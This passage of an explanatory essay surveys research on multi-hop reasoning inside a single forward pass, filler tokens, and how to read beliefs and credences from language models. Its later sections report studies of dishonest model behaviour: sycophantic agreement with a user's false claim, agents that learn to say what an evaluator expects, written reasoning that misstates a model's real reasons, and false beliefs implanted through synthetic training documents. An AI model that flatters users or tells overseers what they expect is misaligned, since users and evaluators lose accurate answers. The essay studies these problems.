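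Something other than depth therefore stops these models at four rotations. The task was also unfamiliar, since the prompt had to include the effect of each rotation on each of the 60 orientations. Training apparently did not teach the models to do this in one pass.

### Questions that link two facts

Much of the research on reasoning in one pass uses familiar facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is", a model can look up the song's performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Researchers call each lookup a hop and call Lennon the bridge entity because he connects the two facts. If each lookup counts as one step, the number of hops is a derivation length.

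Early experiments looked for signs of both hops inside the model. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the first hop is to Stevie Wonder and the second is to his mother. If a model takes the second hop, representing Stevie Wonder more strongly should make its answer more like the one it gives to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The paper reports weaker evidence for the second hop than for the first.

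*Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that models resolve the first hop in their early layers and the second in later ones. A model might therefore fail because it identifies Lennon only after the layers that could look up his spouse have run. Copying the model's internal representation from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. This figure is an upper limit, because it comes from choosing the best pair of layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) has since re-examined whether models resolve hops in layer order, using questions with up to four hops.

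A model could also answer such questions from memory, because many texts mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset allowed shortcuts of this kind. They built a new dataset with stricter controls:

- They removed a question if its starting point and its answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents.
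- They excluded questions that a model might answer correctly from only part of the wording.
- They scored a model only on questions where it knew both facts separately and did not write down the bridge entity.

In a test of 41 models, some questions required combining two facts. Without written reasoning, the best models got about 80% right when the intermediate answer was a country, as in "the national anthem of the country where this university is". They got only about 6% right when it was a year, as in "the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year this person was born", even though the models knew the individual facts in both cases. With written reasoning, accuracy was much higher and varied less between kinds of question.

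The country result comes from only 166 of the dataset's 7,232 questions, those with a country as the bridge entity. Another 6,975 have a year as the bridge entity, so the dataset's average mostly reflects the hardest kind of question. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### How the model learned the facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts so that the models could not have memorized the answers. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on statements about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training also included two-hop questions about other people, with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn how to answer them.

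Afterwards, the models could say whom Russ married and where Hay was born. They could usually work out where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote down the steps. But when they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

The model can access each fact within one pass but needs reasoning tokens to combine them. This fits Soysal's explanation of the bus driver, who can answer about each bus in time but not about both. A lack of depth does not explain the result. Balesni and colleagues argue that if the facts were spread evenly over the layers, the first fact would be stored in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, so accuracy should be about 50% if storage order were the only problem. They also forced one model to store first facts in its lower layers and second facts in higher ones, and it still failed.

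The models succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one they had learned in their original training. For example, a model trained on the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often answer who created Kevin's favourite programming language.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, based on a small transformer they trained from scratch. The training data included every individual fact, but two-hop questions about only some of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact was among those used in the two-hop training questions. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model stayed near chance however long it was trained.

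When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only have to output it, so the upper layers don't learn to look up that fact from a bridge entity. This is a bit like Jack, who can get from his neighbour's name to her apartment but not back. When Zhang and colleagues ran the model's output through the same layers a second time, it could answer every kind of two-hop question, because the layers that had learned a fact could now use it for either hop.

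All these experiments used two hops, but accuracy ranged from chance to about 80%, and was even higher in the small transformer. How the model learned the facts and what kind of entity connects them predict success better than the length of the derivation. The experiments do not separate how often a fact appears in training from the variety of contexts it appears in, so frequency may matter less than variety.

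A model can also do better on a longer derivation than on a shorter one. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, which takes two lookups and one addition. It got 21% of these right, compared with 31% for systems of equations that took four calculations in sequence, perhaps because the equation questions supplied all the numbers. Kimi K2, another large model, did better on the atomic numbers than on the equations, so the order of difficulty also depends on the model.

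### Repeating the question and adding filler

Leviathan and colleagues compared two ways to lengthen a prompt. Repeating the question significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of models and tests and never significantly reduced it. Adding the same amount of text as full stops did not help, which suggests that the extra arithmetic a model does on a longer text is not enough by itself to improve its answers.

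Repeating the prompt helps because a language model processes each token using only the tokens before it. In one test, a model reads a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th. If the prompt is repeated, the model reads the names a second time after it has seen the question. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this test from 21% to 97%. It also helped more on multiple-choice tests when the answer options came before the question.

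Repeating the question helps a model less when it reasons in writing, perhaps because models often begin by restating the question anyway. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports that repetition improved the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B by 3.09 percentage points when the prompt told it to answer directly, but by only 0.67 points with the default prompts.

Early models did not benefit from filler text. *Let’s Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without it, but warns against assuming that this would hold for larger models. More recently, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt found gains in several leading models without any special training. Brauer and colleagues report one of his results from 2026, in which counting up to 300 before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Their own experiments show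 that the size of the gain depends on the question:

| Example question | DeepSeek V3: no filler | DeepSeek V3: filler | Kimi K2: no filler | Kimi K2: filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% | 72% | not reported | not reported |
| The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
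| A system of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

Performance improved most on the equations, although they require calculations in sequence and filler adds no depth. This does not contradict the theorems, because four calculations fit easily within 60 layers. Brauer and colleagues found that filler seems to spread the model's usual calculation over more positions, which may make the calculation more reliable.

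They also found evidence that the model uses the filler positions to work on the question. Filler placed before the question, where the model can't yet take the question into account, did not help. In another test, they copied the model's internal results at the filler positions for one question into its processing of a similar question. The answer to the first question rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

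Other gains from filler must have a different cause. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with filler such as counting, random numbers and lists of animals. Accuracy improved by up to 13 percentage points, but different fillers of about the same length had very different effects. Some raised accuracy when the prompt contained worked examples and lowered it when the prompt did not. In one multiplication test without examples, filler helped even when the researchers prevented the filler positions from using the question, so the model can't have been working on the problem at those positions.

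Brauer and colleagues found a gain from full stops and Leviathan and colleagues did not, although both tested DeepSeek V3. Differences in the prompts may also explain this. Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the full stops, whereas Brauer and colleagues gave them five worked examples that already contained filler.

Extra computation without written steps can extend what a model has access to, but the number of operations is a poor guide to how much, and the number of tokens can be too. Brauer and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 write the filler itself, and its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with 25 counting tokens. Each of these tokens took another forward pass, but none recorded an intermediate result.

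### Mathematics problems with the reasoning removed

He and colleagues tested how much models can solve without written reasoning. They let four models reason about mathematics problems, then replaced the reasoning with filler and made the models answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, the models got between 13% and 33% right this way, and the largest did best. Written reasoning raised every model's score by between 52 and 60 percentage points. On harder problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, replacing the reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 82 percentage points.

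They also cut its reasoning short at different points:

| Share of the reasoning kept | Correct answers | Kept text already contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 60% | 68% |

On these problems, the model could rarely give the right answer before it had written that answer down somewhere. These results may understate what it can do in one pass, because its training prepared it to reason first and the experiment forced it to answer in an unusual situation.

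A problem that takes a person a long time may also be easy for a model in one pass. Multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper takes 16 single-digit multiplications and many additions. Baherwani and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B, given ten worked examples, got 91% of such problems right without written reasoning. But it got almost none right when a problem consisted of five to seven nested arithmetic operations. The single-digit multiplications can be done in parallel, while nested operations have to be done in order because each result feeds into the next. We would expect this difference if the number of layers in sequence matters more than the total number of steps.

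For harder problems, the number of reasoning tokens matters most. On the rotation task, written reasoning helped the Qwen3 models only if they could use at least 512 tokens. Even with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the largest model answered 7.5% of the twelve-rotation problems correctly. We could therefore state a threshold for language models as a number of reasoning tokens, as long as we also fix the prompt, including any repetition or filler.

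## When a language model's answer counts as what it would assert

Suppose we ask a language model whether 1,022,117 is prime, and it answers "yes". This answer is its stated belief. What the model would assert is the answer it would give under conditions that we specify: a wording, a context, a budget of computation, and the aim of answering correctly. The two can differ for three reasons:

1. Another wording or context might lead to another answer. If we ask whether 1,022,117 equals 1009 × 1013, the model only has to check one multiplication.
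2. A larger budget might change the answer. With 500 reasoning tokens, the model could look for factors first.
3. The model might have an aim other than answering correctly. If the user has written that he is proud of finding such a large prime, a model trained to please people may agree with him, even if it has worked out that the number is composite.

We can handle wording, context and budget by stating them. For example, we could say that the model would assert that the number is composite if asked in these words, with no preceding text and a budget of 500 reasoning tokens. This is like a row in an access table with a budget added. The model's aim is harder to handle because we can't set it the way we set a number of tokens.

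Models are easier to study than people in one respect. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. So we can ask it the same question with many wordings and computing budgets without one test affecting the next. By contrast, asking the caretaker about the cellar changed what she could say about the boiler.

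### Reading a degree of belief from the next token

A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it may answer "yes" in one run and "no" in another. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses these probabilities to define the model's credence, or degree of belief, in a claim p, an idea it calls the Minimal Assent Connection. A model minimally assents to p if it gives a high enough probability to "yes" as the next token after the question "Is it the case that p?"

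The probability of "yes" alone would usually be too low a measure of credence. A model can also agree by saying "yeah" or "I couldn't agree more", and it can avoid the question, for instance by replying that an AI model cannot discuss such issues. Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways to assent, do the same for all the ways to dissent, and ignore other replies:

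credence in p = assent ÷ (assent + dissent)

Suppose a model gives these probabilities when we ask whether it is the case that 1,022,117 is prime:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.50 |
| other ways to assent | 0.06 |
| "no" | 0.22 |
| other ways to dissent | 0.02 |
| anything else | 0.20 |

The total is 0.56 for assent and 0.24 for dissent, so the model's credence is 0.56 ÷ 0.80 = 0.70. If we count only "yes" and "no", we get 0.50 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.69. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that this simpler version may be good enough in practice.

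This account doesn't count "I am quite sure that p" as a separate way to assent, because it adds a comment on the model's own confidence. Keeping that comment separate from assent lets us check whether a model that claims to be sure really has a high credence. The account also doesn't assume that the credences in p and "not p" add up to 1. An incoherent model might have a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in "not p", so we ask about each separately.

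The definition specifies the wording of the question but not how much computation the model can do before answering. If we measure the probability of "yes" immediately after the question, it comes from a single forward pass. A model that normally reasons in writing first would give nearly all of its probability at that point to "anything else". To measure its credence after reasoning, we would have to apply the formula at the end of the reasoning tokens. The result would depend on what the model had written, so we would need to average over several runs.

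### Whether the number measures a belief

The formula gives a number for any language model, but Hofweber and colleagues do not think that every model has beliefs. They grant that models represent the world and ask whether any of these representations are beliefs. A false belief is defective just because it is false, but imagining something false is not a mistake. If you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, you are mistaken if you believe that you are, but not if you only imagine it.

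If a model has only learned to predict text, the function of its internal states is to help it do so, and a false representation that improves its predictions serves that function. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models generally have no beliefs, even if they contain an accurate model of the world. Further training can change this. Developers often have people rate a model's answers, then train it to produce answers that get higher ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, being true can become part of the function of the model's internal states. Connecting the model to a camera, or training it on text selected for being true, might have the same effect. As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, however, raters can only reward what they themselves believe to be true.

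Herrmann and Levinstein reject arguments that infer how a system works from the goal of its training. Evolution favoured reproductive success, yet humans track the truth about some things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model may likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. People who accept such arguments and people who reject them could agree about everything that happens inside such a model and still disagree about whether to call it belief. For predicting what a model will say, asking whether it tracks the truth seems more useful than asking whether it has beliefs, since tracking the truth affects its answers whatever its internal states are for.

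For Hofweber and colleagues, the function matters because it determines whether we can criticize a model for being incoherent. They think coherence norms do not apply to a model that has only learned to predict text, since much of that text is contradictory. A model trained to be truthful, however, ought to have consistent beliefs and credences that obey probability theory. Their argument for the second requirement uses the Brier score, for which lower is better. Compare two pairs of credences in p and "not p":

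| Credences in p and "not p" | Total score if p is true | Total score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The second pair is more accurate whether or not p is true, so a model that aims at the truth should not have the first pair. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for every set of credences that violates probability theory, there is another set that obeys it and is more accurate in every possible world.

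This argument brings back logical omniscience, because probability theory requires certainty about arithmetic. A truthful model with a credence of 0.7 in "1,022,117 is prime" would therefore violate the norm, even if it had only one forward pass to answer. Hofweber and colleagues can reply that a norm may apply to a model that fails to meet it. But a standard for what a model should say with limited computation would have to be weaker, like the logical induction criterion.

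It can also be hard to tell why a model contradicts itself. Hofweber and colleagues note that it may have failed to be coherent or may have accurately learned contradictory text. It may also have lacked the computation to notice the conflict, which becomes more likely if the contradiction disappears when we allow more reasoning tokens.

### Looking for belief inside the model

Hofweber and colleagues restrict their account to what they call revealed belief, because it relies on the model's replies. They say it will not work for models that have developed the ability to lie, meaning to assert the opposite of what they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in the model's internal computations instead. One method uses a probe, a separate program that receives the numbers a model has computed for a sentence and tries to work out whether the model treats the sentence as true. They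 propose four conditions for calling such an internal representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it mostly marks true sentences as true on settled questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Otherwise it could not help to explain the model's success.
- Coherence: it is close to consistent and gives the same result for different wordings, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It also covers combinations of sentences.
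- Uniformity: we can read it in the same way for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output. If we change the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

Accuracy alone is not enough to show that a probe detects what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes that were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. Requiring coherence as well does not solve the problem, because a probe could still pick out what most Westerners believe instead of what is true. Those beliefs largely match the truth on the settled questions that researchers can use for testing, but they may differ from it on the open questions where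 we would most like to know what a model believes.

The coherence condition covers differences in wording, but none of the conditions covers what a model could work out with a larger budget. When the model has just read "1,022,117 is prime", it may not yet have computed anything that marks the sentence as false. Herrmann and Levinstein do mention evidence that probes work better at later layers when sentences combine more clauses with words like "and". They suggest that a model might evaluate A, then B, and only then "A and B". This resembles the bus driver's case, except that the computation takes place over layers rather than seconds.

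### Judgments and lasting beliefs

In the draft paper *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) also wants to find beliefs in a model's internal mechanisms, as part of a larger project of explaining AI systems by their propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief or desire towards a claim. This requires knowing the whole claim and not just which concepts are active in the model, because "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" involve the same two concepts. It also requires knowing the model's attitude, since the model might believe the claim, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. His long-term aim is a program that logs these attitudes. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain move will win.

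Chalmers draws on two principles from the philosophy of mind to determine what an internal state represents. One is based on what normally causes the state, and the other on how the state affects later processing and behaviour. These are close to Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions of accuracy and use. He also allows attitudes in an extended sense that does not require a mind, so that even a thermostat can represent the current temperature and have the goal of reaching another one.

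Chalmers distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a system has even when they are inactive, from judgments, which are active at a particular time. In a neural network, dispositional beliefs would be in the learned parameters, and judgments would be in the numbers the network computes as it runs. Chalmers suggests that a model whose verdict depends on the prompt makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this to cases where a person neither clearly believes something nor clearly fails to believe it.

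Chalmers mentions two obstacles to a complete log. The first is that a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so the list may be infinite. Chalmers suggests logging only judgments or the most significant attitudes instead. The second is that we could not always tell what a system believes if this depended on whether its computation ever stops. A budget removes this obstacle, because we can run the model until it answers or uses up the budget.

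### An invented example

Suppose a model is asked whether 1,022,117 is prime. It says "yes" with probability 0.7 if it has to answer at once and with probability 0.2 after 500 reasoning tokens, and otherwise it says "no". We also assume for now that it aims to answer correctly.

The model would probably assert that the number is prime if the threshold is zero reasoning tokens, and that it is not prime if the threshold is 500. If outright belief requires a probability of at least 0.9, the model believes neither claim at either threshold.

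The verdict for the small threshold also depends on how the model normally answers. Soysal's definition uses the procedure that an agent would in fact run. Some models can answer directly, but a model might always write 500 reasoning tokens first:

| Threshold | Model that answers when its budget ends | Model that always writes 500 tokens first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 reasoning tokens | "yes", with probability 0.7 | no answer in time |
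| 500 reasoning tokens | "no", with probability 0.8 | "no", with probability 0.8 |

We could cut off the second model's reasoning and make it answer immediately, as He and colleagues did in their experiments. But the answer would show what the model does when someone interrupts its usual procedure, so on Soysal's definition an immediate "yes" would not show that the model believed the number was prime.

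Whether the later "no" reveals a belief or forms one also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 500 tokens, the model was already disposed to reach this answer in time, so the answer reveals a belief it had before we asked. With a threshold of zero, the reasoning forms a new belief, which lasts only as long as the conversation. Bjerring and Skipper would say the model forms the belief in both cases, and Audi's distinction between having a belief and being ready to form one fits this view. In Chalmers's terms, the "no" is a new judgment whatever the threshold. It also expresses a dispositional belief if we count as believed everything the parameters allow the model to work out within the budget.

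If we ran the model 100 times, the probability of 0.2 could also arise in two relevantly different ways. Every run might end with a credence of about 0.2. Or 80 runs might end with near certainty that the number is composite and 20 with near certainty that it is prime, perhaps because the model finds the factors only if it happens to try Fermat's method. Its answer would then depend on chance, much as the answer about moving to Lisbon depended on the weather. In that second case, it seems more natural to say that each run forms its own belief than that they all reveal a single belief.

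### When the model does not aim to answer correctly

Soysal's definition also assumes that the agent wants to answer correctly. We can assume that Ola meets this sincerity condition, because she has no reason to mislead anyone about the number of students at her school. But a model may not meet it if its training rewarded something other than correct answers.

A model trained to please the user who is proud of his supposed large prime might find the number's factors after 100 reasoning tokens and still congratulate him. A larger budget would not make the model tell him the truth, and might only make the flattery more convincing. Similarly, a model playing a 17th-century doctor might recommend bleeding a patient with a fever, though outside the role it would immediately say that bleeding does not help. On Soysal's definition, neither answer shows what the model believes, because the sincerity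 condition is not met. To apply the definition, we need to know what the model would say if it were trying to answer correctly, and we may not know how to get it to try.

Herrmann and Levinstein mention using bets and payments based on the Brier score to elicit people's credences. People who want to earn as much as possible should then report their real credences. But they point out that a model cannot receive the payment and may not care about money. We could instead tell the model to answer truthfully and ignore what the user hopes to hear. This may well work, but it changes the context, and we cannot tell from the new answer alone whether the model now aims to be correct or has only switched to the kind of answer that people reward after such an instruction.

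The reasoning tokens might show that the model's answer conflicts with what it worked out, for example if it writes down the factors before congratulating the user. But Chalmers warns that written reasoning is often a false account of why a model answered as it did and is likely to leave out important beliefs and goals.

Soysal's broader definition, which counts actions as well as answers, lets us use more evidence. Suppose the model that congratulated the user is later choosing a prime number for his encryption program, and it rejects 1,022,117. This suggests that it believes the number is composite, whatever it told him. We can observe more of this behaviour now than in 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that models offer little to observe besides text, because many models now also run programs and carry out long tasks.

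The broader definition still requires an assumption about the model's aims. A model that believes the number is prime and aims to be correct will say "yes", and so will one that believes it is composite and aims to please. We can tell these models apart by the number they choose for the encryption program only if we assume that they aim to make the program work. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as they help someone who tells the truth, but the two behave very differently.

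A model may also say one thing and do another without being insincere. Looking for a prime might lead it to check for factors, while the user's message did not. An access table would have separate rows for the two tasks, and the circumstances of a question affect what an agent can reach, as Kipper and colleagues argue for people. To test this explanation, we could ask the model the question again with the same budget but without the user's boast. If it now says that the number is composite, it could work out the answer in time, which makes it more likely that the boast affected its aim. But this test is not conclusive, because the boast might instead have distracted the model from checking.

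### Can training guarantee an honest answer?

If we could train a model to always report what it believes, the sincerity condition would hold whenever we asked it something. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines whether developers can ensure this by giving feedback on a model's answers. The difficult questions are those about facts the developers can't observe.

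They describe the situation with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables, including the agent's decisions and rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. In one example, an agent sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. The agent's beliefs are its own causal model of the world, with probabilities. An answer is honest if no other answer is more probable on this model, given what the agent observes. It is truthful if it is true. A football referee who trusts assistants who are right 99% of the time is honest but not truthful when he repeats one of their mistakes.

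During training, an evaluator rewards the agent when its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove two main results:

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that answers so as to maximize its expected reward is dishonest. It gives the answer that it expects the evaluator to accept.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

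Their example of an agent that checks computer code shows how the second proof works. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and all the labels used in training are right. An agent that aims to say whether the code is correct gets the same reward in training as one that aims to say what the engineer would think. Later, both receive code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The first agent reports the bug, while the second says the code is correct. Since both did perfectly in training, a training method that could produce any agent with a perfect record could produce the second.

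The conclusion depends mostly on this last assumption, that the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training. For all the developers know, any such agent could then result, and the conclusion follows quickly. The paper's abstract makes a claim about all training that depends only on the agent's behaviour, but the theorem covers only methods that meet this assumption. The word "impossibility" means only that these methods cannot guarantee an honest agent. The theorem does not show how likely a dishonest agent is, or that training cannot produce an honest one.

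Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of them, and that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes. More importantly here, they set aside limits on computation and assume that all agents make the best possible use of their models. In effect, the agents are logically omniscient about what their own models imply. On this assumption, if a language model's beliefs include the rules of arithmetic, "not prime" is its most probable answer for 1,022,117 from the start. The immediate "yes" in the invented example would then count as dishonest, even though the language model had no time to find the factors.

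One could allow for this by calling an answer honest if it matches what the agent can work out within its budget. The second result would probably still hold, because an honest agent and one that simulates the evaluator could still give the same answers in training. But the budget might affect which of them training produces. If the truth is quick to find, the honest agent has less to compute, since the simulating agent may also have to work out what the evaluator will think. If the truth takes long to find and the evaluator's opinion is easy to guess, simulating the evaluator takes less computation.

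The second result does not apply if the evaluator is right about every question that could come up, but this is unrealistic. It also does not apply if developers have good evidence that their training favours honest agents over simulators. The theorem does not exclude such evidence, which would have to come from studying how models behave on questions outside their training.

Developers could base their feedback on what happens inside a model as well as on its answers, which Friedl and colleagues mention as a subject for future work. This would require a reliable way to find the model's beliefs. But if researchers train a probe only on questions that the evaluator can answer correctly, "this is true" and "the evaluator thinks this is true" will match on every question, so the probe could end up tracking the evaluator's opinion too.

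## Experiments comparing what models say with what they do and encode

In the encryption example, a model told its user that 1,022,117 was prime but rejected the number when choosing a prime for his program. Researchers have begun to look for such mismatches by comparing a model's answers with its choices and its internal computations. A mismatch can come from the wording or context, the budget, or the model's aim, so what an experiment can show depends on which of these it varied.

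### Predicting a model's choices from its other answers

If a model has a degree of belief about something, its answers to different questions about that thing should be consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. Each task had 500 cases, and for each case a model gave three likelihood estimates and 13 yes-or-no decisions, all as separate responses.

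Twelve of the decisions came in sets of three that should all have the same answer. One set about the kidney patient was:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is four times as costly as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

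If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 20%. The same calculation applies to the costs.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. The model's stated probability varies around z. Its decisions are also partly random, but "yes" becomes more likely as z increases:

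odds of "yes" = (odds of z ÷ odds of the cut-off)^β

The odds of a probability are the probability divided by one minus the probability. The cut-off is the value of z at which the model chooses "yes" half the time, and β measures how strongly its choice depends on z. Suppose the cut-off is 20% and z is 30%. Their odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio of the second to the first is 1.71. The model then chooses "yes" 63% of the time if β is 1 and 94% of the time if β is 5.

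Smolin and Wilder estimated these quantities for each model from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three estimates alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered roughly 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. They conclude that attributing beliefs to highly capable language models is useful, but that attributing them to early ones is not necessarily useful.

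Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in one of the other two forms. In people, a dislike of risk might explain this, so it doesn't show that a model has no degree of belief. The strongest models showed little of this effect. For the best models, a single stated probability also gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. Asking directly is therefore a good way to measure their degree of belief, at least in tasks like these.

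The experiment measured the effect of wording, which was small for capable models. It can't rule out a difference in aim, because a model that estimated what the user hoped to hear and decided accordingly would be just as predictable. It also didn't measure the effect of the budget, because the prompts asked the models to reason before answering but nothing controlled how long they reasoned.

### One model, many conversations

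The same model can reason differently in two conversations and so reach different answers. To find out how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without stating a number, then asked for a probability five times after each chain of reasoning.

Typically, about half the variation in a model's 25 answers to a case was between chains, and the other half was between answers that followed the same chain. The reasoning therefore made a difference, since the average answer would otherwise have been about the same after every chain. But it didn't settle everything, since all five answers after the same chain would then have agreed.

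In a second test, they predicted a model's decisions from its estimates, and its estimates from its decisions. The two responses followed either the same chain of reasoning or different ones. Predictions were generally better with the same chain, sometimes much better, but responses from a different chain were usually still informative. A model seems to start each conversation with similar beliefs from its training, which its reasoning in that conversation then changes.

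This makes it more realistic to imagine, as in the invented example, a model that finds the factors in only some runs. It is also a reason to average over several runs when we apply the Minimal Assent Connection after reasoning.

The chains differ in content and may also differ in length. If one chain leads to 20% and another to 60%, we cannot tell whether the second contains more computation or only a different argument.

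### Answers that a model recognizes but does not give

A model may also encode an answer that it never gives. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, for example who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. Then they scored every answer in three main ways:

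- by the probability that the model gives this answer to the question
- by the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct
- by a probe, trained on other questions to detect whether an answer is correct

They measure knowledge by comparing each correct answer with each incorrect one and counting how often the correct one has the higher score. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. The list for the model Gemma 2 9B contained two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs:

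| Score | "Volvo Buses" | "BMW" | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of giving the answer | almost 0 | 0.76 | 3 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.98 | 0.94 | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 0.47 | 0.02 | 8 of 8 |

The probe did better than the other scores for every model and every type of question. On average, it measured 40% more knowledge than the best of them (57% more for Gemma and 14% more for Llama). For 9% of the questions, it gave the correct answer the highest score even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

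Some of these successes could be luck. A random score would rank a correct answer above four wrong ones a fifth of the time, but above 99 wrong ones only 1% of the time. The 9% is therefore more impressive if the models gave many different wrong answers.

Part of the gap arises because the probe and the model are given different tasks. The probe scores an answer using the model's internal numbers after the model has read that answer, whereas a model responding to the original question must find the answer itself, like the person looking for an English word that ends in MT. Asking the model whether a given answer is correct removes this difference, and doing so gave better results than using the model's probability of producing the answer.

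But the probe was better still, and neither the wording nor the budget obviously explains why. The models also had no apparent reason to mislead anyone about record labels. More likely, the information is present in a form the model does not use. The probe may be like component C in Stalnaker's machine, the added part that made such information usable. If so, it shows what one could get out of the model with an additional part, which is not enough to count as the model's own belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use requires evidence that the model relies on the representation, and comparing scores does not provide that evidence.

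Sampling 1,000 answers also takes much more computation than giving one. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose the best of the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them. However, the extra computation only produces more attempts, without adding reasoning to any of them.

### False facts learned in training

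Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, approached the problem from the other side. They tried to give a model a false belief and then tested whether it behaved like a real one. Their 24 false claims ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They implanted each one separately in Llama 3.3 70B, in three ways:

- by a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation, that argues for the claim
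- by editing the model's parameters directly
- by training the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat the claim as true, along with 40,000 ordinary web documents

One of the claims was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. A model that believed this should use it when writing a program for a smart oven, and even when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. The system prompt and the documents generally led models to apply the claims in such ways, though less so for the most absurd claims, while editing the parameters usually did not.

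The difference between prompting and training on documents appeared when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it "actually" believed. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four rounds. Models with only the system prompt often gave up the claim. Models trained on the documents mostly kept it, except for some of the most absurd claims, and often tried to convince the other model that it was wrong.

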